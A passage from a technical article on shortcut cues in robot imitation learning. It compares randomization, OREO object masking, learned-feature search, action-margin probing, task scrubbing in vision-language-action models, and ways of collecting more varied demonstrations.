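| Broad randomization | A range of properties to vary | A simulator or many edited copies |
| Dropping whole objects at random | Nothing about the cue | Longer training |
| Searching learned features | A score for each trial run, or an expert to consult | Trial runs, including bad ones |
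| Measuring or suppressing task information | Task labels | Access to the network, and tuning |
| Varied real recordings | Conditions that don't depend on the task | People's time and equipment |

#### Broad randomization

Randomization can remove a cue that nobody suspected if the software happens to vary it. A simulator can vary properties that image editing can't change, such as mass and the arm's starting pose.

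Simple random distortions are easy to apply, but they don't always help. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) tested them on 27 Atari games in which the player's previous action appeared on the screen as a small number, a cue that de Haan and colleagues had introduced. Ordinary behavioural cloning averaged 73.2% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Shifting the images by a few pixels raised the average to 88.1%, while blanking out a random square lowered it to 69.5%.

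For faint patterns, adversarial training is the more direct method. It repeatedly finds the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, and trains the network on the changed images. People have to set the size of the change but don't need to know what the pattern is. This training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, because the network stops using features that do help it predict.

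#### Dropping whole objects

The same 2021 paper introduced OREO, which regularizes the policy by hiding whole objects from it during training. A network first learns to describe each patch of an image with one of 512 codes, and patches with similar content tend to share a code. OREO then drops each code with probability one half, wherever it occurs in the image:

L = −log π(a | f(s) ⊙ M)

Here s is the image, f(s) is a grid of features, a is the expert's action, and M is a mask that is 0 wherever the code has been dropped. If the mug and the wood each have one code, OREO hides the wood and shows the mug in a quarter of the training steps. A policy that relies on the wood does badly on those steps. But OREO hides the mug and shows the wood in another quarter, so it spreads the policy's reliance over everything in view without identifying which object matters.

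On the 27 games, OREO averaged 105.6%, while DropBlock, which drops random blocks of features without using codes, averaged 91.7%. The medians were much closer, at 51.2% and 49.8%, so a few games account for much of OREO's lead. OREO had the best score in 15 games but did worse than plain cloning in some others, such as Asterix, where it scored 181 and cloning scored 292. In a driving test, OREO raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 18% to 30% on routes with moving obstacles.

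Training with OREO took six hours instead of three. With only five demonstrations, OREO lost its advantage over the simpler methods, probably because the codes are hard to learn from so little data. A robot's owner may have no more than that. OREO also works only on images, so it can't hide joint readings. A faint pattern across the whole picture would probably survive, since every remaining patch contains part of it.

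#### Searching and inspecting internal features

de Haan and colleagues search for the cue among features that a network has learned and nobody has labelled. The network compresses each game image into 30 or 50 numbers, which should ideally each describe one aspect of the scene. A single policy trains with random subsets of these numbers hidden, so it can act on any subset. The software then runs the policy with different subsets and keeps the numbers that go with higher scores. Thirty numbers allow more than a billion subsets, so the method estimates each number's contribution separately with a linear regression.

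In two of three Atari games, the policy then performed as well as one trained on the same kind of compressed images without the printed action. People could also identify the cue afterwards, because when de Haan and colleagues varied the numbers that the search had rejected in Pong, the printed digit changed while the ball and paddles did not move.

The method depends on the numbers being well separated. In a simple simulated task where a car has to climb a hill, de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs so that each number carried information from all of them. This lowered the score from −137 to −145 after 30 trial runs, and from −140 to −165 after 20 questions to an expert. Compression also discards detail that the policy may need. *Object-Aware Regularization* reports that trial runs improved this method only slightly in its own Atari tests. On a real arm, any trial run of a bad subset could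 also break objects.

Gerigk and colleagues look inside vision-language-action models without running the robot. They fine-tuned seven models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then paired the images of one task with the instruction of the other. For such a pairing x, let h(x) be the network's internal features just before it produces an action. The vector c_task is the average of these features for the instructed task in its usual view, and c_cue is the average for the task that usually goes with the image. The action margin is

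m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

If the averages c_task and c_cue are 4 units apart, and h(x) is 3 units from c_task and 1 from c_cue, the margin is +0.5, and the features are closer to those for the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin correlated closely with how often the robot went for the wrong bowl (a rank correlation of 0.83). Calculating the margin requires task labels but no name for the cue, so a high margin shows that something in the image overrides the instruction without identifying what it is.

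The models differed widely even though they trained on the same data. SmolVLA, a small model, never followed the viewpoint, while a version of SmolVLA built on π0's vision-language model followed the viewpoint most. Gerigk and colleagues then blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. In the three models they examined this way, the image pushed the features towards the wrong task in early layers. How much the instruction later corrected this varied by model.

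Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features alone, and trains the image-processing part of the network to make that classifier fail. The instruction then becomes the more reliable guide to the task. Gerigk and colleagues report that this often eliminated the shortcut, in simulation and on real robots. Task scrubbing wouldn't stop the mug robot from relying on the wood grain, though, because the grain indicates where the mug is, not which task to do. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) also changes what the network represents instead of adding data, and reports smaller performance drops than comparable methods under the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus.

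#### Varied real recordings

New recordings can break correlations with things nobody has noticed, including faint camera noise and the behaviour of a particular arm, as long as these don't vary with the task. If a team records all the mug demonstrations on Monday and all the spoon demonstrations on Tuesday, anything that changed overnight becomes a cue to the task. Shuffling the tasks within each day, and across cameras and operators, weakens all these correlations and takes little more than extra set-up time.

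Xing and colleagues offer a way to check a collection for variety without naming any feature. With u and v as the image features of two randomly chosen recordings, scaled to length 1, their measure is

S = 1 / E[exp(−t‖u − v‖²)]

With t set to 20, a group of identical images scores 1, and a group in which every squared distance is 0.1 scores e², or about 7.4. Even DROID, a recent robot dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude below common image datasets. The measure reflects only what the pretrained vision models represent, so it could miss a faint pattern.

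Success rates can also miss early progress. In simulation, Xing and colleagues found that as the data became more varied, policies first stopped following the misleading viewpoint and only later began to complete the right task. A team that counts only successes might give up on useful data too soon.

Shuffling doesn't help with a cue that never changes. If one camera filmed every demonstration, the team has to add a second camera before the policy can learn to ignore the first one's noise. Shuffling also doesn't stop the policy from copying its previous action, because the previous action predicts the next one in any smooth movement, whoever makes it and wherever they record it.
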